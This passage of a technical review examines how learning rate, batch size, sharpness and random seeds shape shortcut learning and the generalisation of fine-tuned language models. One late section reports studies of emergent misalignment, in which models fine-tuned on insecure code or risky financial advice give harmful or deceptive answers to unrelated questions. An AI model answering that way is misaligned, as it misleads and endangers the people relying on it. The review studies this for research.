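To compare the learning rate with other settings, Barsbey and colleagues varied one setting at a time in ResNet-18. The lowest accuracies were around 70% on coloured digits, 25% on photographs paired with digits and 86% on Double MNIST. The highest were:

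| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Photographs with digits | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| Weight decay | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |

The batch-size row is the most relevant to noise, because shrinking the batch from 100 images to 3 makes the gradient noisier without changing the learning rate. This gave nearly the same gain as raising the learning rate. But smaller batches also mean more steps per pass through the data, and weight decay did about as well without adding any noise, so noise is probably one of several ways to reduce reliance on a shortcut.

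### Confident mistakes on the exceptions

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large learning rates to their effect on the exceptions, the training examples for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Early in training, a network learns the shortcut at any learning rate, so it gets the typical examples right and the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate then makes the network's weights and outputs grow quickly, so its predictions become confident, whether right or wrong.

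If a network trained with cross-entropy prefers one of two classes by a margin k, its loss is ln(1 + e^(−k)) when it is right and ln(1 + e^k) when it is wrong. As k grows, the loss on right answers shrinks exponentially and the loss on wrong answers grows roughly in proportion to k. Suppose the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 2.5% of the examples. At a margin of 1, these exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss, and at a margin of 5 they contribute 95%. The gradient then comes mostly from the exceptions, which pushes the network toward the core feature. At a small learning rate, this pressure is weaker and the network can memorise the exceptions while keeping the shortcut.

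Across several datasets, accuracy without the shortcut correlated very strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the batch loss. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network predicts poorly, greatly improved accuracy on the coloured digits. This offers some support for a causal link, which the correlation alone can't establish. Large gradients on wrong answers also explained why mislabelled images still gained at the edge of stability under cross-entropy.

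The explanation depends on some training images in which colour and shape disagree. If they agree in every image, a network that uses colour makes no confident mistakes, and nothing pushes it toward shape. So these results don't show that a large learning rate would determine which feature a network uses when the two always agree.

The effect also appears early in training. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. The networks kept nearly all the benefit of the large rate even when the decrease was complete by step 1,000. At a batch size of 100, that is two passes through the data, so slow drift among perfect solutions is an unlikely cause. Sparse activity, another effect of large steps, is also an unlikely cause, because accuracy improved at learning rates too small to make activity sparser.

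Barsbey and colleagues estimated how much each pixel in ordinary photographs contributed to a network's prediction. Networks trained with large learning rates relied less on backgrounds and more on the outlines of objects. Their example images exaggerate the contrast, because they chose images that most large-rate networks classified correctly and most small-rate networks did not. But they also measured the background's share of the pixel contributions, which was lower at high learning rates.

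They report averages over at least three seeds without the spread, so the results mainly show a shift in the average. But a very high average limits disagreement, because two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one is wrong. Networks that average 95.7% on Double MNIST therefore disagree on fewer than 9% of test images. Networks at the low end, which average 42%, might disagree often, or might all follow the brighter digit and agree almost perfectly. So the large learning rate gave close agreement, but we can't tell whether it increased agreement.

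### Shortcut learning as a game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue for the stronger conclusion that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts while minibatch SGD favours core features. Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members tend to switch to whichever strategy has the highest payoff. In this model, the players are the training examples, and each example's strategy is the subnetwork its gradient mainly trains, either core or shortcut. An example's payoff is the fall in its loss. In each round, the strategy with the higher average payoff gains one example, and a few others switch at random.

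Let w₁ and w₂ measure how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have already had, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure the interference between them. Define

a = 1 + γw₂ − w₁

d = 1 − w₂ − γw₁

The payoffs are then:

| An example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | a | −γa |
| Shortcut | γd | d |

For γ = 0.5, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.4, a is 1.2 and d is 0.6. Each strategy does best when the other examples use it too, so the population can settle on either one. With full batches, each example's payoff depends on the population average, and the core strategy has the higher payoff only if more than 57% of the examples use it. Leaving the shortcut therefore takes more random switches than leaving the core strategy. By the theorem for full-batch descent, the population spends almost all its time on the shortcut as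 random switching becomes very rare.

Random batches change this because a batch may happen to contain only core examples. Each of them then gets a payoff of 1.2, while a shortcut example can never get more than 0.6. The core strategy can therefore spread from a small group, but the shortcut gains no similar advantage from a lucky grouping. According to a second theorem, with enough training examples, the population spends almost all its time on the core strategy.

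These assumptions limit how far the conclusion applies to real training. The theorems concern infinitely long runs, and the lucky groupings can be extremely rare. Suppose 10 of 100 examples use the core strategy and each batch holds 10 examples. With the payoffs above, the core strategy has the higher payoff only if all 10 of its examples land in the same batch, which happens in about one in 1.7 trillion random shuffles.

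The minibatch theorem also assumes that a is larger than d, which is true in the example because the shortcut subnetwork has had more training and has less loss left to remove. Full-batch descent favours the shortcut only while the shortcut isn't too far ahead in training. With γ = 0.1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5, the core strategy needs only 38% of the examples to reduce the loss more than the shortcut does, so the model predicts that full-batch descent favours the core feature.

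In a continuous version of the model, stronger optimisation noise moves the proportion of core examples toward one half. It therefore helps the core feature when the shortcut would otherwise dominate, and would hurt it in the opposite case. (The published conditions for this result and the full-batch theorem each contain an inequality that points the wrong way. The conditions described here are the ones the proofs need.)

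The model also assumes that separate subnetworks have formed. To check this, Li and colleagues retrained the final layer of a digit classifier to recognise either the digit class or its colour. Of the 32 neurons feeding into that layer, the digit task used three and the colour task used one. This supports some separation near the output, but the theorems require it throughout the network.

Their main experiment used coloured digits, with colour matching the label in 90% of training images. Full-batch and minibatch training both fitted the data perfectly. After training, the gradients of individual images grouped mainly by colour in the full-batch network and by digit in the network trained with batches of 128. Reliance on colour also fell as the batch size decreased. This agrees with the batch-size results of Barsbey and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't test the game itself, and poor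 tuning can also put full-batch training at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues report test accuracies of 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for minibatch training, but don't report the spread across seeds. Colour still helped predict the label in those test images, so the gap doesn't directly measure shortcut use.

Random noise in the images increased reliance on colour, the opposite of minibatch noise's effect. Li and colleagues explain this with a result about finding patterns in noisy data. If a pattern has strength β and the noise has strength σ, the squared alignment between the true and recovered patterns approaches 1 − σ²/β² when β is larger than σ, and zero otherwise. With noise of strength 1, the squared alignment is 75% for a pattern of strength 2 and zero for one of strength 0.9. Colour accounted for more of the variation between images than digit class did (25% against 17%),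 so increasing noise would make the digit pattern undetectable first.

### Why colour wins an exact tie

When several cues predict the label perfectly, no training example contradicts the simplest one, so nothing pushes a network to abandon it. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks strongly preferred colour to other equally predictive cues, and they also tested how stable a network's reliance on each cue was. They trained networks to use one particular cue, moved the weights a random distance away, and retrained on data in which all the cues agreed.

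Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large displacements, while those that started near a shape, size or orientation solution gradually switched to colour as the displacement grew. Colour therefore had the largest basin and orientation the smallest. Scimeca and colleagues also found a path of nearly zero loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution, and the networks along most of it relied on colour.

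They attribute the size of the colour basin to the simplicity of the colour cue. To estimate each cue's complexity, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Simple functions correspond to far more weight settings than complex ones, so training is more likely to find them.

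The same pattern was weaker for faces. When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, networks relied on ethnicity most and age least. Results again varied too little across ten random initialisations to change this order. The large differences in complexity and basin size could explain this consistency without any contribution from noise.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that the preferred cue can depend on the amount of data. They treat a network as an ideal compressor that minimises

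(bits needed to describe the model) + N × (average excess bits needed to describe a label)

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour model but saves 0.1 bits per label. The compressor then switches from colour to shape at 10,000 examples. If the cues tie exactly, shape saves nothing, so colour wins at any N. This theory predicts one preferred solution for a given amount of data and doesn't address variation between seeds.

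### Does penalising sharpness balance the features?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims for flat solutions directly. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, to

w̃ = w + ρ∇L/|∇L|

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights w a small distance in the direction that most increases the loss. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. The loss rises more steeply around a sharp solution, so this procedure penalises sharpness. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that SAM also helps a network learn several features at once, for reasons that don't depend on flatness.

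Their simplest example has an easy feature and a hard feature, and each predicts the label perfectly. The output is v₁Φ₁ + v₂Φ₂, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the network's internal signals for the easy and hard features, and v₁ and v₂ are the output weights. Suppose v₁ = 2, v₂ = 0.5, Φ₁ = 1 and Φ₂ = 0.2 for a typical example with a positive label. With ρ = 1.5, moving only the output weights in the direction that increases the loss changes them to about 0.53 and 0.21.

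This changes the gradient in two ways. First, the example now looks less well learned, so its weight in the gradient rises from 0.11 to 0.36. The network can therefore keep learning the hard feature from examples that the easy feature already classifies correctly. Second, the ratio v₂/v₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.39, so the network learns the hard feature faster relative to the easy one. Springer and colleagues reproduced each effect separately in the simple example. Each improved the hard feature, and together they matched the full benefit of the method.

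The table shows the percentage error of a new final layer in recognising each feature from a larger network's internal representation. This layer was trained on data in which the features were no longer correlated. Values are means and standard deviations over four seeds. The last two datasets pair photographs of objects or clothing with handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
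|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9 ± 1.15 | 8.7 ± 0.51 | 20.9 ± 0.93 | 15.1 ± 1.10 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 ± 2.28 | 7.8 ± 0.50 | 21.8 ± 0.99 | 19.7 ± 2.00 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.03 | 12.7 ± 1.05 | 10.2 ± 0.51 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 5.8 ± 4.15 | 0.3 ± 0.10 | 11.6 ± 1.93 | 10.5 ± 0.36 |

SAM lowered the average error for every hard feature. It may also make runs with different seeds more alike in some cases, but not consistently. With four seeds, one standard deviation has to be about four times the other before the difference in spread stands out clearly from chance. Three comparisons meet that standard (the easy feature in Waterbirds and both features in FMNIST-MNIST), and SAM reduced the spread in all three. For the hard features in CelebA and Waterbirds, the spread was slightly or noticeably larger with SAM.

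These errors show what information a network has available, but not which cue determines its answers. A network can represent both features well and still base its output on one. In tests by Barsbey and colleagues, an adaptive version of SAM reached only 34.1% accuracy on photographs paired with digits, while a large learning rate reached 47.5%. Adaptive SAM may have improved the representation without making the original final layer use it.

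### Does flatness predict which cue a network uses?

Sharpness has a poor record of predicting how networks behave on new inputs, even inputs from the same source as the training set, which weakens the case that flatness controls which cue they use. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cites earlier studies that found a correlation between sharpness and generalisation and more recent ones that found little or none, and proposes a new measure of sharpness to restore the correlation.

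Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, accept that networks can generalise well no matter how large the trace or largest eigenvalue of their Hessian is. They instead propose a soft rank of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions with substantial curvature. They show that this measure captures the expected gap between training and test loss when the dataset is very large and certain conditions hold, including that the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

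Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. In artificial classification tasks, they tightened the boundary between classes and found that sharpness could rise even when the networks generalised perfectly. A sharp solution may therefore be the right one for a task that requires fine distinctions.

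When cues predict the label equally well, a network's ordinary test accuracy is the same whichever cue it uses, so even a perfect predictor of that accuracy couldn't show which one it uses. Sharpness could show this only if it predicted how the network behaves when the cues conflict.

Apart from Juneja and colleagues' work on sentence classifiers, the evidence is thin and mixed. Barsbey and colleagues report initial evidence that the wide minima found by large learning rates are associated with greater use of core features. But when Scimeca and colleagues plotted the loss around their solutions, those that relied on colour lay in flatter regions than those that relied on orientation, so a preference for flatness would strengthen the colour shortcut. These findings are compatible if sharpness depends on the function being learned, as Mason-Williams and colleagues argue. The flatter solution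 could then use the core feature in one dataset and the shortcut in another.

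## How differently do fine-tuned language models generalise when only the seed changes?

Fine-tuning runs with different seeds start out almost identical because nearly all their initial weights come from the same pretrained model. They can still end up generalising very differently. The best-known demonstration used the BERT sentence classifiers that Juneja and colleagues later compared. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, changing only the data order and the output layer's initial weights. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

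They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" does not imply "The artists saw the manager", but a model that answers "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first will get this pair wrong. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%, with a mean of 41% and a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If the copies had split into two groups near the extremes, the standard deviation would have been about twice as large, so the scores look more like one wide cluster.

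The copies also shared some mistakes. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The doctor was paid by the actor", nearly every copy wrongly concluded that the doctor paid the actor, and none scored above 4%. So changing the seed had almost no effect on constructions like this one, although it had a large effect on some others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so which one training reaches is arbitrary. They didn't examine the loss surface themselves, but Juneja and colleagues later found barriers between some of these fine-tuned models. McCoy and colleagues also kept the learning rate and batch size fixed, so their experiment can't show whether more noise would have widened or narrowed the spread.

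### Separating initial weights from data order

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues used separate seeds for the output layer's initial weights and the data order. They fine-tuned a larger version of BERT with every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders on three small datasets, and 15 of each on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all. The table shows the standard deviation of the validation score, first across all runs and then, on average, among runs that shared one of the two seeds.

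| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same initial weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3,700 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Entailment | 2,500 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Grammaticality | 8,600 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Sentiment | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the initial weights and the data order contribute about equally to the variance between runs. But on the three small datasets, fixing the seed for either one removes only about 6% to 21% of that variance. Most of the rest depends on how particular initial weights combine with a particular data order, or on other randomness, such as the masks from 10% dropout.

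They also report that the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task. But they picked these seeds after seeing the results, which makes a significant difference more likely to appear by chance. With 25 seeds there are 300 pairs to compare. After a correction for the number of pairs, only two of the eight differences remain significant: initial weights on the paraphrase task and data order on the sentiment task.

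On the paraphrase and entailment tasks, the scores did form two clusters, but the lower one consisted mostly of runs that diverged during training and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. These runs failed to learn the task, so the two clusters don't show that noise selects among equally good solutions. The learning rate and batch size were again the same in every run.

Failed runs may also explain some of the variation in newer work. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. They changed only the seed and did not separate its effects. Two runs agreed on 98% of answers in sentiment classification but only 68% in a small test of cause and effect.

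Accuracy varied most on one version of the entailment task, where five runs had a mean of 69.6% and a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Two of the runs had probably collapsed to giving every pair the less common label, which scores about 47.3%. Two runs at that score and three at about 84.5% would produce this mean and standard deviation. A different setup for the same task averaged 84.0%.

### A lottery in pretraining

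McCoy and colleagues suspected that copies of BERT would vary even more if each one had its own pretraining run. Repeating the pretraining of a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did it with small transformers in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text states geometric facts about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, but identifies them only by code numbers, so a model has to work out the map from these facts.

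The researchers pretrained 278 models for 656,000 steps each. The seed set the initial weights and the data order, while the learning-rate schedule and batch size stayed the same. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

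The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but the share of correct answers on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park do not count scores up to 0.205 as real generalisation, because models whose pretraining never related the two groups could score almost that high.

| Score on the mixed test | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.205 | 216 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
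| 0.40 or more | 3 |

The runs form one large cluster of failures with a thin tail of successes. Most of the failed runs had still learned the fine-tuning task, since the median accuracy on new examples from within a group was 0.89.

Pretraining loss explained only 17% of the variance in generalisation. To control for it more tightly, Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 266 models from the point where it first reached a set loss on held-out text. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Models that had reached that loss in fewer steps did slightly better.

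### How much does the fine-tuning seed add?

Yang and Park next fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each. Fine-tuning added no randomly initialised layers, so all 14 runs of a model started from the same weights.

| Pretrained model | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Good | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Borderline | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
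| Borderline | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Borderline | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The good models always generalised and the poor ones never did, but whether the borderline models generalised could depend on the order of the examples.

In this experiment the pretraining seed accounts for 90% of the variance, but Yang and Park chose the seven models to cover the whole range, which inflates the figure. A random sample of 43 models with 10 fine-tuning seeds each gives a fairer estimate of 74%. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

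The remaining 26% is about as direct a measurement as exists of how much arbitrary variation minibatch noise adds during fine-tuning, but it averages over very different cases. Most pretrained models score near the floor, where scores have little room to vary, so poor models may look more stable than they are.

### Neither the initial weights nor the data order is lucky alone

A pretraining seed could produce a good model because of its initial weights or its data order. To separate the two, Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained a new model for each of the 90 ways of combining one seed's initial weights with another's data order. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with the average score of the new models that used its initial weights (−0.12) or its data order (0.02).

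Models with the initial weights of the highest-scoring original seed averaged only 0.15 when trained with other data orders. Of the 90 new models, 14 (16%) scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the original 278, so recombining the initial weights and data orders of these seeds worked no better than drawing new seeds.

Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction between initial weights and data order. But they trained only one model per combination, so they can't distinguish an interaction from variation that would appear if they reran the same combination on hardware that rounds slightly differently.

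### Moving a representation from one model to another

The models that scored well seem to have formed a better internal map of the cities. To test this, Yang and Park continued training two poor models on ordinary pretraining text and then fine-tuned them. During both stages, they trained the models to bring their fifth-layer activity closer to that of one of the best models. The poor models' scores rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27.

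Making the poor models copy the good model's predictions instead brought their output probabilities much closer to the good model's, but their fine-tuning scores stayed at about 0.07. Two models can therefore make very similar predictions on the pretraining text and still generalise differently later.

In a variant of the setup, Yang and Park gave models the true coordinates of every city, which raised the score from 0.17 to 0.90. Giving each city a consistent but wrong position left the score at 0.17. This contrast is strong evidence that the geometry matters. The gap between 0.28 and 0.90 shows how incomplete the transfer was. They did not find which property of a naturally learned map makes it good, and simple geometric summaries barely predicted the outcome.

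Fine-tuning can also hide poor initial representations. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the fifth layer during fine-tuning, many models could no longer fit even the fine-tuning task, and the range of accuracy within the groups widened to 0.10–0.86. Without the penalty, these models had fitted the examples by changing their representations, but they then usually failed on the mixed test.

### The same test in Pythia

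Two sizes of the public language model Pythia, with 160 million and 410 million weights, each come in ten versions pretrained with different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then asked the models for the country of people for whom the models had seen only the separate facts.

Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger one. Each model had one fine-tuning run in this comparison, so the ranges mix the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Ten models are also too few to say much about clusters.

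The main comparisons in the transfer experiment used four fine-tuning seeds. In the weakest small model, copying a deep layer from a stronger model raised the score from 0.22 to 0.40, while pulling the layer toward its own original state gave only 0.26. The larger models showed similar gains, but only in deep layers and when the pull was weak. Representations can therefore carry the effect of a pretraining seed in real language models too, though these models are very small by current standards.

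### Do larger models agree more?

Larger models may converge on more similar predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of models pretrained with different seeds. The models' predictions grew sharply more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This last phase was faster in larger models, and the smallest never reached it. But more similar predictions may not make models fine-tune alike, since they did not in Yang and Park's copying experiment.

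In another experiment, larger models differed more sharply between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines small language models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, using data that mostly fits two rules. On a test where the rules conflict, a model scores 100% if it follows sentence structure and 0% if it follows word order. Across seeds, the scores of three-layer models formed one cluster around 70%, while those of six-layer models formed two, with most at 100% and some at 0%. The mix of training examples also determined whether there were one or two clusters.

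A single cluster at 70% means that each run applies the rules inconsistently, to about the same degree, not that the runs have settled on a rule. The larger models were more consistent within a run but differed more between runs.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, on 128 sentence pairs. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs for models fine-tuned on SNLI, a standard dataset of sentence pairs.

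| Test | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, same source as training | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI, similar pairs from other sources | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 84.1 ± 5.1 |
| HANS | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |
| PAWS, pairs with reordered words | 49.7 ± 4.1 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |

These models are more than 250 times larger than BERT but show the same pattern, with near-perfect agreement on familiar data and more variation elsewhere. Three runs are too few to show whether the results cluster. When the same OLMo2 model was trained on MNLI instead, even its accuracy on MNLI varied by 12 points between runs, so a wide spread on the other tests may partly reflect how well each run learned the task it was trained on.

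*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in the seed, which set the data order and the random starting values of one of the LoRA matrices. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually quote. A difference between two training recipes can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

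### When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The seed seems likely to matter here, because the training examples don't show how the model should answer those questions.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with LoRA, using two seeds for almost all of them. For each seed, they trained one copy on insecure code and one on secure code, then scored both for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored, for the six models with a significant difference on at least one seed.

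| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 | Second only, in the opposite direction |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect inconsistent in the three models where only the second seed gave significant misalignment. But a result can be significant on one seed and not on another even when the seeds differ little. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the seeds differ by 0.95 points, less than the standard error of about 1.4 implied by the reported p-values. There is clearer evidence of a difference between seeds for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected, although the effect is small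 in both directions.

Timing also varied. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 with one seed, but with the other this held only up to step 12. Two runs that go through the same changes at different speeds would differ at a fixed step, even if they ended up the same.

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. The alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. This improvement can't be attributed to lower noise, because a smaller learning rate also shortens every step, so the weights move less overall. Early stopping, which also limits how far the weights move, had a similar benefit in the open models.

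Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched more directly for alternative solutions. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. Such pairs seemed to exist in small evaluations, but the differences shrank as they added more test answers. Changing the learning rate did not make the model noticeably safer. The schedules may all have led to the same solution, or to different ones with the same broad misalignment.

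### Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that receive a high reward. GRPO, a common method, compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. In this setting, the seed affects both the order of the prompts and which answers the model generates.

Three recent papers each repeated their training with three seeds and found little variation between seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) covers agents that develop machine-learning systems, *WinDOM* (2026) covers models that locate items on a screen, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers programming.

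| Study | Weights | What the seed changed | Variation in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | Task order, generated attempts | 46.8% to 48.8% |
| *WinDOM* | 4 billion | Choice and order of prompts, generated answers | Range of 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | Not separated | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | Not separated | Standard deviation below 0.5 points |

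This is reasonable evidence that typical runs reach similar success rates, but only weak evidence against a second cluster of runs with quite different results. If one run in five belonged to such a cluster, a sample of three runs would include none of them about half the time.

*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports four GRPO runs that split into two clusters. The runs trained a model with three billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle. Two reached 43–47% accuracy and two collapsed to 7.7%. With the same seeds, versions that adjusted the puzzles' difficulty during training never fell below 19%. The lower cluster consists of failed runs, like the diverged BERT runs, so we can learn little from it about equally good solutions.

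Whether a fine-tuned model collapses can depend on the learning rate rather than the seed. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a three-billion-weight model learned from answers that earlier versions of itself had generated. At the higher learning rates, three runs with different seeds all collapsed in the same batch of answers. At lower rates, all three stayed stable for 500 steps, though at the lowest two the runs were too short to rule out a later collapse.

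Runs with similar success rates may also behave differently. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward rules using a measure of how far a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Three seeds trained with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the effect changed sign between seeds. Three trained with a reward for faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, while the accuracy runs alone span 0.18, so a comparison of one run from each group could have favoured either reward.

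Reinforcement learning might vary more across seeds than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on its own randomly sampled answers. *SD-Search* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for two reinforcement-learning methods and 0.007 for a supervised one, but five seeds are too few to establish such a small difference.

### What can these experiments attribute to gradient noise?

When runs share every initial weight and differ only in data order, any spread in the results comes from minibatch noise, apart from rounding. Yang and Park's repeated fine-tuning meets this condition. The BERT experiments come close, since only the new output layer starts out random. In the version Dodge and colleagues used, that layer holds 0.0006% of the weights, but they found that even those weights can matter. LoRA has a similar complication, because one of its matrices starts out random.

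*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains small transformers on bracket sequences that fit two rules, using a separate seed for data order. It then tests them on other sequences, where a model following one rule scores 100% and a model following the other scores 0%. This design is useful for studying ties between rules because it can show whether data order alone changes which one a model learns.

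Even then, "data order caused the difference" is a weaker claim than it appears. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes how a seed can flip between generalising and not generalising when small models learn arithmetic. It connects this to Summers and Dinneen's finding that tiny numerical differences cause as much variation as a new seed. If rounding alone can flip a run, a new data order may act only as another small disturbance. Researchers could check by repeating some runs with every seed unchanged, on hardware that doesn't round identically each time.

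Variation from the test itself is easier to remove. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluates nine models 20 times each without retraining them, and finds standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics tests. *WinDOM* and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* avoid this variation by always taking the model's most likely next word.

Differences between seeds are harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, because the seed changes the training data as well as the noise around a fixed loss. A model that happens to find a good answer early will train on it and produce more like it. The drift theories for label noise and minibatch noise don't cover this feedback.

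The larger gap is that we don't know how much the runs would have differed with less noise, so we can't say that noise selected among the solutions. The seed comparisons above kept the batch size fixed, and the few experiments that changed the learning rate also changed the size of the steps, so neither isolates the effect of noise.

A better experiment would fine-tune many pretrained models to the same loss, using several data orders for each model at each of two batch sizes. In Yang and Park's random sample, the variance from the fine-tuning seed was about a third as large as the variance between pretrained models. At that ratio, if a smaller batch doubled the variance from the fine-tuning seed, the variance between pretrained models would have to fall by more than a third for the extra noise to make the runs more alike overall.
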